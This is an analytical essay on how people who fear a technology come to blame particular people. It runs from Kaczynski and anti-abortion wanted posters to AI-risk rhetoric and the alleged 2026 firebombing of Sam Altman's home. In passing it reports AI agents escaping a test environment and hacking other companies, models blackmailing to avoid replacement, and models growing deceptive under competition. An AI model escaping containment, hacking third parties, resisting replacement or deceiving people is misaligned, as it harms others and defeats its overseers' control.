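Kaczynski held that a small change to a long-term trend soon wears off, so by his own theory killing a scientist would achieve little. He killed to get attention for his ideas. Without violence, he wrote, few people would have read or remembered them, so "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression. That makes his victims mainly symbolic targets, and an attacker who chooses victims as symbols has little reason to check the facts about a particular person. Kaczynski was careless about who his victims were. He killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, because he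 believed that Mosser's firm had repaired Exxon's image after an oil spill. According to the Los Angeles Times, Mosser never worked on the spill. A bomb that Kaczynski meant for the head of a forestry association killed the man's successor, Gilbert Murray.

The manifesto appeared 17 years after the first bomb, so it may be a later justification for choices that Kaczynski had made for other reasons. Before the FBI identified him, a criminologist guessed that the bomber had failed in a scientific career and that a personal grudge had grown into a crusade. Kaczynski's case shows that blaming an impersonal system does not reliably stop people from attacking its members, but one case can't show how often they do.

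### Scientists, executives and their families

Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025), a study of violent opposition to technology, describes later attackers who reasoned much as Kaczynski did. From 2011 a Mexican group called Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (roughly, "individualists tending towards the wild") attacked researchers in nanotechnology and computer science. It also claimed to have killed a biotechnology researcher at Mexico's national university, though extremist groups have a motive to exaggerate. In 2012 two Italian anarchists, Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai, shot Roberto Adinolfi in the leg. Adinolfi was the chief executive of the nuclear company Ansaldo Nucleare.

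A Greek anarchist group praised the shooting of Adinolfi as a blow against a "high priest of the new totalitarianism of science and technology". The phrase presents a manager as a priest of a false religion, and it would have fitted anyone in his job. Lubrano also describes attacks on installations, such as the sabotage that halted production at Tesla's factory near Berlin in 2024. Stopping a factory has an immediate practical effect that wounding one executive could hardly have.

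From the 1980s to the 2000s, most opponents of animal experiments took no part in violence, but members of the Animal Liberation Front and smaller groups moved from damaging property to attacking people. Militants sent letter bombs to individual researchers, planted car bombs and ran long campaigns of intimidation against researchers and their families. Several researchers left their field.

Attacking these targets served a largely practical purpose, since some experiments might end if a researcher gave up. The same reasoning put researchers' relatives in danger, although they had never experimented on an animal, because threatening them could pressure the researcher. British campaigners also pressured companies that supplied the laboratories, hoping to make it impossible to do business with animal research. The campaign's list of possible targets therefore grew, even though each attack focused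 on someone within reach.

The militants argued that laws protecting a harmful practice are illegitimate and that a higher duty justifies acting against the people involved. Like the villager who attacks a factory only to save his family, a person can accept this argument without believing that anyone is evil.

### Wanted posters and the Nuremberg Files

American opponents of abortion named doctors on posters, and three of those doctors were killed soon afterwards. *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, a 2002 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, describes the posters and the killings. Posters headed "WANTED" and "unWANTED" gave Dr David Gunn's photograph and personal details, and one asked readers to pray, fast and urge him to stop performing abortions. In March 1993 Michael Griffin shot him dead outside a Florida clinic. That August someone shot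 and killed George Patterson, who ran the clinic and had also appeared on a poster. Paul Hill, who had helped make a poster about John Britton, killed him in July 1994.

Many anti-abortion activists condemned the killings. Some who favoured force broke away and founded the American Coalition of Life Activists. In January 1995 the coalition presented a poster headed "GUILTY", which named thirteen doctors and gave several home addresses. The poster offered $5,000 for information leading to a doctor's arrest, conviction and loss of licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. A second poster that summer named one doctor and offered $500 to any group in the coalition that persuaded him to stop performing abortions.

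In 1996 the coalition unveiled the "Nuremberg Files", which it described as evidence for future trials like those of the Nazis. The website opened a year later and listed about 200 people as abortionists and about 200 others, including judges, politicians, police officers, spouses and supporters of abortion rights. A doctor's name appeared in black if he was still working, in grey if he had been wounded, and with a line through it if he was dead.

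Four doctors and two clinics sued the activists under a law against threatening people who provide abortions, and a jury awarded them about $107 million. In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Activists Advocates For Life* (Kozinski, 2001), a panel of three judges threw out the verdict. The panel reasoned that the activists had exposed the doctors to violence by unrelated people but had not threatened to hurt them, and that the constitution protects such speech. Eleven judges then reheard the case and sided with the doctors, six to five, but sent the punitive damages back for review.

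The Constitution protects people who advocate violence, unless they are inciting imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. It does not protect a "true threat", which the Ninth Circuit defined as a statement that a reasonable person would expect its audience to take as a serious expression of intent to hurt them. The doctors also had to show that the activists meant to intimidate them.

The majority agreed that the posters contained no threatening language. But three doctors had died after appearing on similar posters, so the format had come to mean death for any doctor shown on one, and the coalition knew this. One of its leaders testified that he would be afraid in a doctor's place. The judges compared the posters to the rental trucks that a man had parked at an abortion clinic after a bomber used the same kind of truck in Oklahoma City. They were more lenient about the website, because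 collecting names for imaginary trials was protected speech. The Files on the website counted as a threat only because they listed these four doctors, who were also on the posters, and crossed off the dead.

The coalition relied on an earlier case about names. During a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi in the 1960s, civil rights organizers read out and published the names of black shoppers who broke it. One leader said that boycott breakers would have their necks broken, and someone fired birdshot at two of their houses. The Supreme Court still held that the constitution protected his speeches and the organizers' use of social pressure. The Ninth Circuit found the coalition's case different because in Mississippi the leader had been speaking off the cuff and had singled out no individual, nobody in the movement had a history of breaking necks, and people kept shopping at the boycotted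 stores. So American law allows activists to publish names to shame people, and even to make them fear losing their neighbours' respect.

Kozinski, dissenting from the Ninth Circuit majority, argued that a threat must warn of violence by the speaker or his associates. Nobody connected with the posters of Gunn and Patterson had killed them, and of the people who made the posters, only Hill had used violence. Kozinski wrote that, by their own evidence, the doctors feared the attention of abortion opponents across the country rather than the defendants. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court later made threats somewhat harder to prove by requiring evidence that the speaker was at least reckless about whether his words would seem threatening.

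Kozinski's account may be the weaker one for a frightened doctor, but it describes well how two people who never meet can each play a part in targeting someone, when one publishes a name and an address and the other decides to be violent. But the court record doesn't show that this happened. Hill helped to make the poster of Britton, so he hardly needed it to choose a victim. To know whether the posters raised the risk, someone would have to count the doctors who appeared on one and were not harmed.

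The posters had an effect even when nobody fired a shot. A magazine allied with the coalition wrote that many doctors had quit out of fear after Gunn's murder, and one of the doctors who sued stopped practising for a while. Once some people on earlier lists have been killed, a new list can make others stop their work through fear alone.

### The killing of Brian Thompson

In December 2024 a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione with the murder. A text attributed to Mangione says the health care industry does harm on a vast scale, and its grievance is not purely personal. If he wrote it and fired the shots, he chose Thompson at least partly as a representative of that industry. The killing had no known connection with belief in a coming catastrophe, so people can pick targets from a group they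 blame without holding such a belief.

About a week later, Emerson College asked American voters whether "the actions of the killer" were acceptable. According to Axios' *41% of young voters say UnitedHealthcare CEO killing "acceptable"* (2024), 68% found them unacceptable and 17% found them acceptable. The Washington Examiner's *Plurality of young voters believe UnitedHealthcare CEO killing was justified* reports that among voters aged 18 to 29, 41% found the actions acceptable, 40% found them unacceptable and 19% were neutral. Among those aged 50 and over, at most 10% found them acceptable.

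The widely reported 41% includes people who chose "somewhat acceptable", and a lead of one point among young voters is too small to mean anything. Respondents also risked nothing by judging a stranger's crime, and some may have used the question to express their opinion of insurance companies. Even so, 17% is far more than the 2.0% of adults who told Wintemute's team in 2024 that violence was usually or always justified for political aims in general. The two questions are too different for a strict comparison, but the answers suggest that some people who reject violence in principle will excuse a particular killing when the victim stands for something they hate.

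Public sympathy might encourage someone who is already considering a crime. Federal prosecutors accuse a warehouse worker of setting fire to a distribution centre in California in April 2026, in anger over low pay. In a recorded phone call, he allegedly compared the fire to Thompson's killing and predicted that "a lot of people are going to understand".

### Protecting one target can endanger another

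A large company can hire bodyguards for its chief executive, but an attacker may then choose someone else. Researchers call this the substitution effect. In 1993, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found evidence of it in records of international terrorism. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations rose.

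Suppose that without bodyguards there would be ten attacks on executives over some period, and that with bodyguards there are four. If three of the six deterred attackers turn on somebody else, the bodyguards have prevented three attacks and moved three. A company that counted only attacks on its executives would credit its bodyguards with twice as much as they had achieved. (The figures are invented.)

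How easily an attacker switches targets depends on why he chose the first one. If he has a private grudge against one executive, no one else will do. If he wants a symbol, he may settle for a junior employee, a local official or a building with the company's name on it. If he wants to stop something, he needs another target whose loss would have the same effect, and there may not be one. The people most likely to be attacked as substitutes are therefore often those with the least say in the decision that angered him. The accountability gap can also put these people at risk from the start, if an attacker cannot tell who made the decision.

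Bodyguards are still worth having, because some attackers give up when they meet an obstacle, and others are delayed long enough that a relative or the police may notice what they are planning. But a company that protects only its best-known people leaves out most of those an attacker might target instead. It can give receptionists and junior researchers, who will never have bodyguards, a contact who will act on the threats they report.

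## Whom AI risk arguments blame

People who warn about AI explain the danger in several ways. In race framing, it comes from competition and incentives that no single person controls. In villain framing, it comes from the bad character or intentions of particular people. In indifferent-machine framing, it comes from the AI itself, which might destroy humanity without malice because its goals do not include keeping people alive.

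A writer can combine the framing of AI as an indifferent machine with either of the other two, because the writer still has to explain why people are building it. Six questions help tell the framings apart. What causes the danger? Does anyone intend it? Does the writer name people? Does the writer call them evil or mistaken? Can they change? What remedy follows?

### A demon that nobody believes in

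The best-known image of the race comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog in July 2014. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which an ancient god said to have demanded child sacrifice stands for money, war and prisons. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He grants that "nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything", but he likes Ginsberg's answer, Moloch, because imagining someone behind the system makes it obvious that nobody is there.

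Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* collects the passages in which Alexander describes such traps, which work like the competition between the ten factories. Anyone who will not sacrifice something of value loses to a rival who will. Once every competitor has made the sacrifice, they are as evenly matched as before, but all have lost what they gave up. *Notes From Moloch* adds a local example, in which schools moved the start of the year from late August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for year-end tests. Once every school has done this, none has an advantage, and every family has lost its August holiday.

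Alexander says this differs from calling capitalists greedy. He grants that some are, but says others face such intense competition that anyone who doesn't act greedily "will be outcompeted and replaced by people who do". His argument suggests a test for any text about blame, which is whether the danger would be the same if someone else took the blamed person's job tomorrow. In Alexander's account, it would be. His remedy is coordination and, in the end, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to stop the competition. The essay therefore gave many people a reason to want the technology, as well as teaching them to fear a race.

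The researchers Batu El and James Zou borrowed the name for a study, described on Language Log, in which they trained language models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models had instructions to be truthful. Competition can therefore produce dishonesty that nobody asked for, but whoever chooses to train models for sales and votes is partly responsible for the result.

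*Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue that parodies Alexander's essay, blames humanity's troubles on Mot, a demon of insufficient technology. One of its speakers suspects that Moloch appeals to people because of a few blatant failures. When everyone is stuck in a situation nobody wants, he says, it is "natural to start blaming enemy action". If he is right, Moloch may be popular partly because people want an enemy to blame, even though the idea was meant to explain such situations without one.

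### The companies' account of their own race

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country "is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they named nobody as the cause. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" towards AI that improves itself, in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The word "willing" implies that the companies could choose to stop, whereas in Alexander's account they have no such choice.

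Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People looking for villains would blame these signatories, but the text they signed blames no one. They know the pressure at first hand, but they also have an interest in an explanation that excuses them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose a restraint that they feel unable to adopt alone.

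The claim that nobody in the AI race has any choice is too strong, since two recent decisions suggest that companies have some control over when they train new models. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. In November, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Even so, a company that can delay training by six weeks may be unable to delay it by two years.

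Amodei also avoids blaming a rival. He warns readers against dismissing the Hugging Face incident as "the failure of one company", because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He proposes starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and after that governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

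Amodei also cites those states as one reason to reject a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Unlike the race between companies, the race between countries has a "them". He does not call these governments evil, and he wants to negotiate with them, but the Chinese reaction was still hostile. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the reaction included the phrase "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and shut China out of the rules.

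Amodei also believes that it matters a great deal who runs the leading company. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He founded Anthropic on the theory that its existence would make AI safer. On this theory, replacing a careful chief executive with a careless one would increase the danger. Any argument that Amodei's choices have helped therefore also strengthens his critics' case for holding him and his rivals responsible for choices that have not.

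### A machine without malice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the most widely known book-length argument that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. The AI in their argument would be indifferent to whether people suffered, unlike a villain who wants them to suffer. Yudkowsky once wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you."

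*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why people are building AI despite the risk. It quotes Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, as having "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this attitude is part of the explanation, but they don't think it is the main one for most laboratories or the only one for Musk.

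Their main explanation comes under the heading "The Banality of Self-Destruction", which replaces "evil" in Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil". They write that it is "no anomaly at all for mad scientists to kill themselves by mistake". One of their examples is Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer whose own engine killed him in 1930. "Mad" is an insult, but "by mistake" matters more here, because people who are making a mistake can learn of it and stop.

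Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to accusing people of bad intentions on another page of the site, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They write that some leading researchers and executives think the world might be better without humans. They quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Someone who would welcome human extinction is a much worse enemy than someone who would cause it by accident. But Sutton was asking his listeners a question, and Yudkowsky and Soares respond to his view as one of several philosophical objections.

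The book's remedy is an international ban on building superintelligence, which states would enforce, if necessary, by destroying a forbidden data centre. Government force against a building is very different from a private attack on a person. The "anyone" in the title also passes the replacement test, since the builder's character does not change the result.

Certainty about the danger does not require moral absolutism, though it can look like it. Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that when he asked MIRI's staff why he should recommend a grant to them rather than to better-connected groups, they answered "moral clarity". He describes himself and most people in AI safety as uncertain, confused and looking for the least bad small steps. The MIRI authors are surer than Alexander that building the machine is deadly, but they still describe most of its builders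 as people making a mistake.

### Campaigners who speak of murder

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, uses stronger language about people. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its methods to those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, climate groups that break the law openly but nonviolently. Until then, most people worried about AI had worked with laboratories, research centres and think tanks, partly because they wanted to be taken seriously.

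In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organizer announced a sit-in at the company's gate in October 2024 to draw attention to "the recklessness of AI corporations". He said that the group was non-violent and refused to work with any activist who planned otherwise. In another document, Stop AI wrote that "OpenAI is knowingly risking everyone's lives", and demanded the closure of OpenAI and a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities in all areas. Being reckless and knowingly risking lives are different charges, but neither implies that anyone wants people to die.

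Kirchner went further in November 2025, shortly before a court hearing in a case against him and two other members. Techdirt quotes a press release in which he spoke of a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI from developing superintelligence. He said developing it "is equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved and everyone else on earth. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, or at least extreme indifference to life, so he was accusing the developers of more than taking a risk. By saying "allowing", he also accused people who stand by. Someone who took him literally could conclude that using force would be defending others, without believing that anyone at OpenAI was evil.

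Kirchner missed the hearing, and callers told police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI's public demands, however, were for laws and closures, and in public it protested by sitting in front of a gate. The reported threats are therefore not a good reason to read violence into everything the group had written.

Hunger strikers outside two laboratories in September 2025 also directed their demands at people. Outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, Reichstadter called on its managers and staff to stop actions he considered reckless. Protesters outside Google DeepMind in London wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to pause if other companies did. At a later protest by the same campaign, the organizers asked the heads of several companies, "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?" (SFist, 2026).

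The organizers cited these leaders' statements as reasons for hope. Hassabis had said he was open to a conditional pause, and Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The organizers also complained that Anthropic had dropped a promise to stop if its AI became too dangerous. SFist pointed out that a pause by every company would require Chinese companies to agree. The organizers named particular leaders because they thought those leaders could agree to a pause, which implies that they did not consider the leaders irredeemable.

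PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, distanced itself from Stop AI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both founders of Stop AI had belonged to PauseAI. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, because they wanted to break the law. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says many people in the industry believe "they are trapped in an AI race they cannot stop". PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers who used to work in the industry. An organization that recruits from laboratories has a practical as well as a moral reason not to call the people who work there evil. After someone attacked Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment and wished him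 and his family safety.

### Seven texts compared

| Text | Cause of the danger | Does anyone intend it? | Who is named, and how | Can they change? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meditations on Moloch* | Competition that rewards sacrificing other values | No | Nobody: "no one else has any choice in the matter" | Only together | Coordination, and finally a benevolent AI |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | "Intense competitive pressure" | No | Nobody | Yes, with government help | International tools for slowing down |
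| Amodei, both essays | "A race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" | No | Authoritarian states, as rivals | Yes, by example and law | Evaluators, speed limits, agreements between states |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A machine with other goals, and people who build it | Not the machine; a few people might accept it | Musk, Sutton and others, mostly as mistaken | Yes: "Humanity could still decide not to build it" | International ban |
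| Stop AI | Companies that go on building | They know the risk | OpenAI, as "knowingly risking everyone's lives" | Only if someone forces them | Permanent ban and closure of OpenAI |
| Protest described by SFist | Companies that will not stop alone | No | Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI, as people who can keep or break promises | Yes | Conditional pause |
| PauseAI | A race whose participants feel trapped | No | Industry workers, as possible allies | Yes, and some have left | Pause through dialogue and politics |

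Villain framing in the full sense, which traces the danger to somebody's bad character, is hard to find in these seven texts. None of them calls a named developer evil by nature. Kirchner's press release comes nearest, but even that is about what the company is doing. These are prominent public texts, though, and the people who wrote them knew that reporters and lawyers would read them. Private messages and anonymous posts may be harsher, and seven texts are too few to show how common each framing is.

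The table also distinguishes naming people from blaming them. The protesters who put their question to several chief executives named more people than Stop AI did in its demand for a ban, but had a better opinion of those they named.

### Blaming the race and the people who run it

Many critics accept that there is a race and still hold its participants responsible. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. He observes that Anthropic is winning. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is sincere, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, with Amodei holding so much power. Another chief executive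 of Anthropic would have the same conflict of interest, so Karpf's complaint passes the replacement test, although his headline names Amodei.

The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is making the race worse. In his view, the company races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and this makes its rivals hurry too. He adds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

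His point exposes a weakness in treating "the race" and "the racers" as alternative culprits, because the pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google consists largely of what the other two decide to do. A person can therefore describe the same facts as a trap or as a set of choices, and will probably call them a trap when excusing someone and choices when accusing someone.

Starting the AI race and continuing it also call for separate judgements. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* accuses the leaders in its headline of starting the race. Several of them did help to start it, and none of them can now end it alone, but that does not settle whether they should have started it.

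In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called the heads of AI companies "tech lords" who "act like priests who know Latin", as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported. He meant that they hide behind jargon. The Greek anarchists who celebrated the shooting of Roberto Adinolfi had also called their enemy a priest, but they meant that he served a false and tyrannical religion. Because the metaphors are nearly the same, the remedy a speaker proposes is a better guide to what he means. Khanna asked Amodei to state publicly how likely he thinks a disaster is. He also wanted a ban on AI that improves itself, and civil or criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law.

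A remedy can punish individuals without assuming they are villains. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The law would apply to whoever ran a company, and it would help an executive who wanted to slow down, because rivals would have to obey it too. Other lawmakers have criticized Amodei but plainly regard him as someone they can talk to. Ted Lieu, a congressman who wants every company to be able to switch off its models, began a public message to Amodei by thanking him for his leadership on safety.

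Someone can lose hope in an opponent without expecting a catastrophe, as the computer scientist Newport does in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He favours AI progress and blames the "eccentric way this small group of companies is trying to achieve it", finding the companies "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". He doesn't call anyone evil, but he says outright that these people will not change, which Stop AI's organizers never quite said, though their fears were far greater.

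One of the first readers to comment on Newport's essay supplied the names he had left out: Altman, Greg Brockman, Musk, the Amodeis, Mark Zuckerberg and "their well-paid cultists". This is only one rude comment, but it shows how readers can narrow a general accusation to particular people when the writer has not.

### The enemies of the other side

Dualism also appears among supporters of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen included a list of enemies in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), among them "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He clearly refused to demonize his opponents, writing that the enemies were bad ideas and not bad people. But he also wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Kirchner used the same word for the opposite policy. Both men count the deaths they expect from a decision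 as killings by whoever makes it, and anyone who reasons this way about a technology that might save or destroy millions will see opponents as murderers.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from the same year, Andreessen compared people who worry about AI to a "millenarian apocalypse cult". People who use the insult "doomer cult" make the same comparison. Wessinger objects that the word "cult" dehumanizes people, and that objection applies to engineers too. Calling a group a cult also doesn't show that its claims about AI are wrong, since a group can behave like a sect and still be right.

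The investor Peter Thiel went much further in private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he said the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, would today be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. Thiel fears a tyrannical world government that wins power by promising to save people from disaster.

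Of the examples here, Thiel's comes closest to exemplary dualism, because it connects living people with a figure of absolute evil. He spoke of someone *like* Yudkowsky, which is slightly weaker than naming Yudkowsky himself, and a speculative lecture is far from an attack. But the harshest religious language in this debate came from an opponent of slowing AI development, so a researcher who looked for dualism only among people who fear AI would miss it.

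Most attacks on AI safety advocates are milder and concern their honesty. According to WLRN, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", a word that implies somebody is lying. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) describes "AI doomsayers" for whom alarm is "a route to celebrity and political influence". The columnist examines the past associations of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", but then concedes that AI poses real risks and that nobody's connections can settle the argument. Politicians face this kind of suspicion about their motives every day, and it closely resembles the suspicion that Amodei's warnings are a marketing ploy before a sale of shares.

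Some hostility comes from critics who dislike both the AI companies and the people who warn about them. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of wanting superintelligence eventually, once people can control it, to reach a utopia. The article argues that reaching this utopia "would almost certainly entail the extinction of our species". Yudkowsky and Soares had made much the same accusation against some AI researchers, saying that they tolerated human extinction. In both cases the critic infers what someone would welcome from their views about the distant future. Such charges are serious because they concern ultimate purposes, and hard to disprove because nobody has yet had the chance to act on those purposes.

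### What polls about AI leave out

Surveys of support for regulation do not show whom the public blames. Stop AI cites a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively aim to prevent superintelligence, and 76% agreed that keeping AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities should be an important policy goal. Stop AI's organizers took these answers as evidence that they exercise "the will of the people". But someone could give both answers while blaming Altman, China, investors, competition or nobody, and could support preventing superintelligence without supporting the barricading of offices.

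Pollsters studying blame would first have to ask who or what is responsible for the danger, without suggesting names. They could then ask whether the people in charge are evil, careless, mistaken or trapped, and whether a different person in the same job would act differently. Answers to the last question would separate people who blame the race to build AI from people who blame its leaders.

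## Attacks and threats connected with fear of AI

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the young Texan accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home in April 2026, had blamed the race to build AI and the people who lead it. People have compared several other incidents to the attack, but the evidence that fear of AI caused them is much weaker. In some cases, nobody has shown that the people involved expected a catastrophe.

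### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Three days after the attack, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore to the federal allegations in *Criminal Complaint*. Moreno-Gama, then 20, allegedly travelled to San Francisco and, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, but nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

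The police who arrested him there found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document in three parts. In the first part, headed "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" because he was urging others to kill. He also listed names and addresses of apparent board members and chief executives of AI companies, and of investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California added in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had asked others to join his movement, and had emailed a version of the document to his former college on the day of the attack.

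If he wrote the document, he went through every stage of identifying targets, from an industry to the people who run and finance it, and then to their addresses. The document also suggests why he would attack one man when many companies are building AI. If he hoped that others would follow him, he did not need to believe that one death would stop the race. In that respect he resembles Kaczynski, who killed to get attention for his ideas.

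Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. San Francisco's district attorney separately charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the state charges carry a possible sentence of 19 years to life.

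Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty in the state case. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The damage to the gate fits that description, but the document would be strong evidence that he intended to kill. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show that they had enough evidence for a trial.

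U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials, but some news reports left out this condition.

### The race and the villains in his essays

Moreno-Gama published six long posts on the blogging site Substack between January and March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). Because he wrote them before the attack, they are better evidence of his views on blame than anything he might say in his own defence.

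He argued in *AI Existential Risk*, written under the name morenogama (2026), that an "Intelligence race" would probably end in human extinction. His reasons were that AI is improving exponentially and will soon do its own research, and that nobody knows how to make it share human interests. For the second, he relied on Anthropic experiments in which AI models in invented scenarios blackmailed a fictional employee or let him die to avoid being replaced. He called extinction "nearly certain" and recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

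Neither claim depends on anyone being evil. When Moreno-Gama first asked why developers ignored the danger, he answered, "I don't know, but it doesn't matter." He attacked their character later, when replying to people who doubted that anyone would race towards a technology that could kill them. Race dynamics could explain this, but he wrote that the people racing "probably don't think like you do". He described them as "most likely sociopathic/psychopathic", repeated grave, unproven accusations against Altman, and compared the leaders' interest in living for ever to Jeffrey Epstein's.

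He did mention competition, but he used it to explain the villains, writing that a lack of strong morals "should be expected from such competitive business scenes". Scott Alexander had argued that because competition replaces anyone who is not greedy, blaming greedy individuals misses the point. But a reader who accepts that premise can also conclude that whoever has reached the top must be a bad person.

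In *A Eulogy for Man*, another of the posts, Moreno-Gama wrote that humanity was building its successor because "a few insecure men at the top" had decided to. He contrasted good leaders, who try to bring their people closer to paradise, with corrupt ones, who treat other people's lives as pieces in a game. The contrast resembles radical dualism, but he placed most of humanity between the two, as "wandering" people whom addiction can corrupt and loss can improve. He also denied that good and evil exist outside human minds. He demonized AI leaders in places, but he was less absolutist than Asahara or the Freemen.

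Some of the essay comes closer to dehumanization. Moreno-Gama thought that kindness to strangers distinguishes people from the rest of nature, which only competes to survive. He wrote that cruel and greedy men therefore do not represent mankind and "only represent nature itself". In *AI Existential Risk*, he similarly compared the executives' way of thinking to that of AI. On this view, the machines and the people building them both threaten humanity because they don't care about anyone else.

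Moreno-Gama's other descriptions are milder. He called the coming extinction "mass suicide, manslaughter and disinterest", and manslaughter, unlike murder, does not require an intention to kill. His letter to Altman also assumes that Altman could change, which would make little sense if he thought Altman was evil by nature. But he allegedly wrote the letter when he was about to try to kill Altman. Aum's followers also murdered people whose souls they thought they were saving, so believing that someone can be redeemed does not reliably protect that person.

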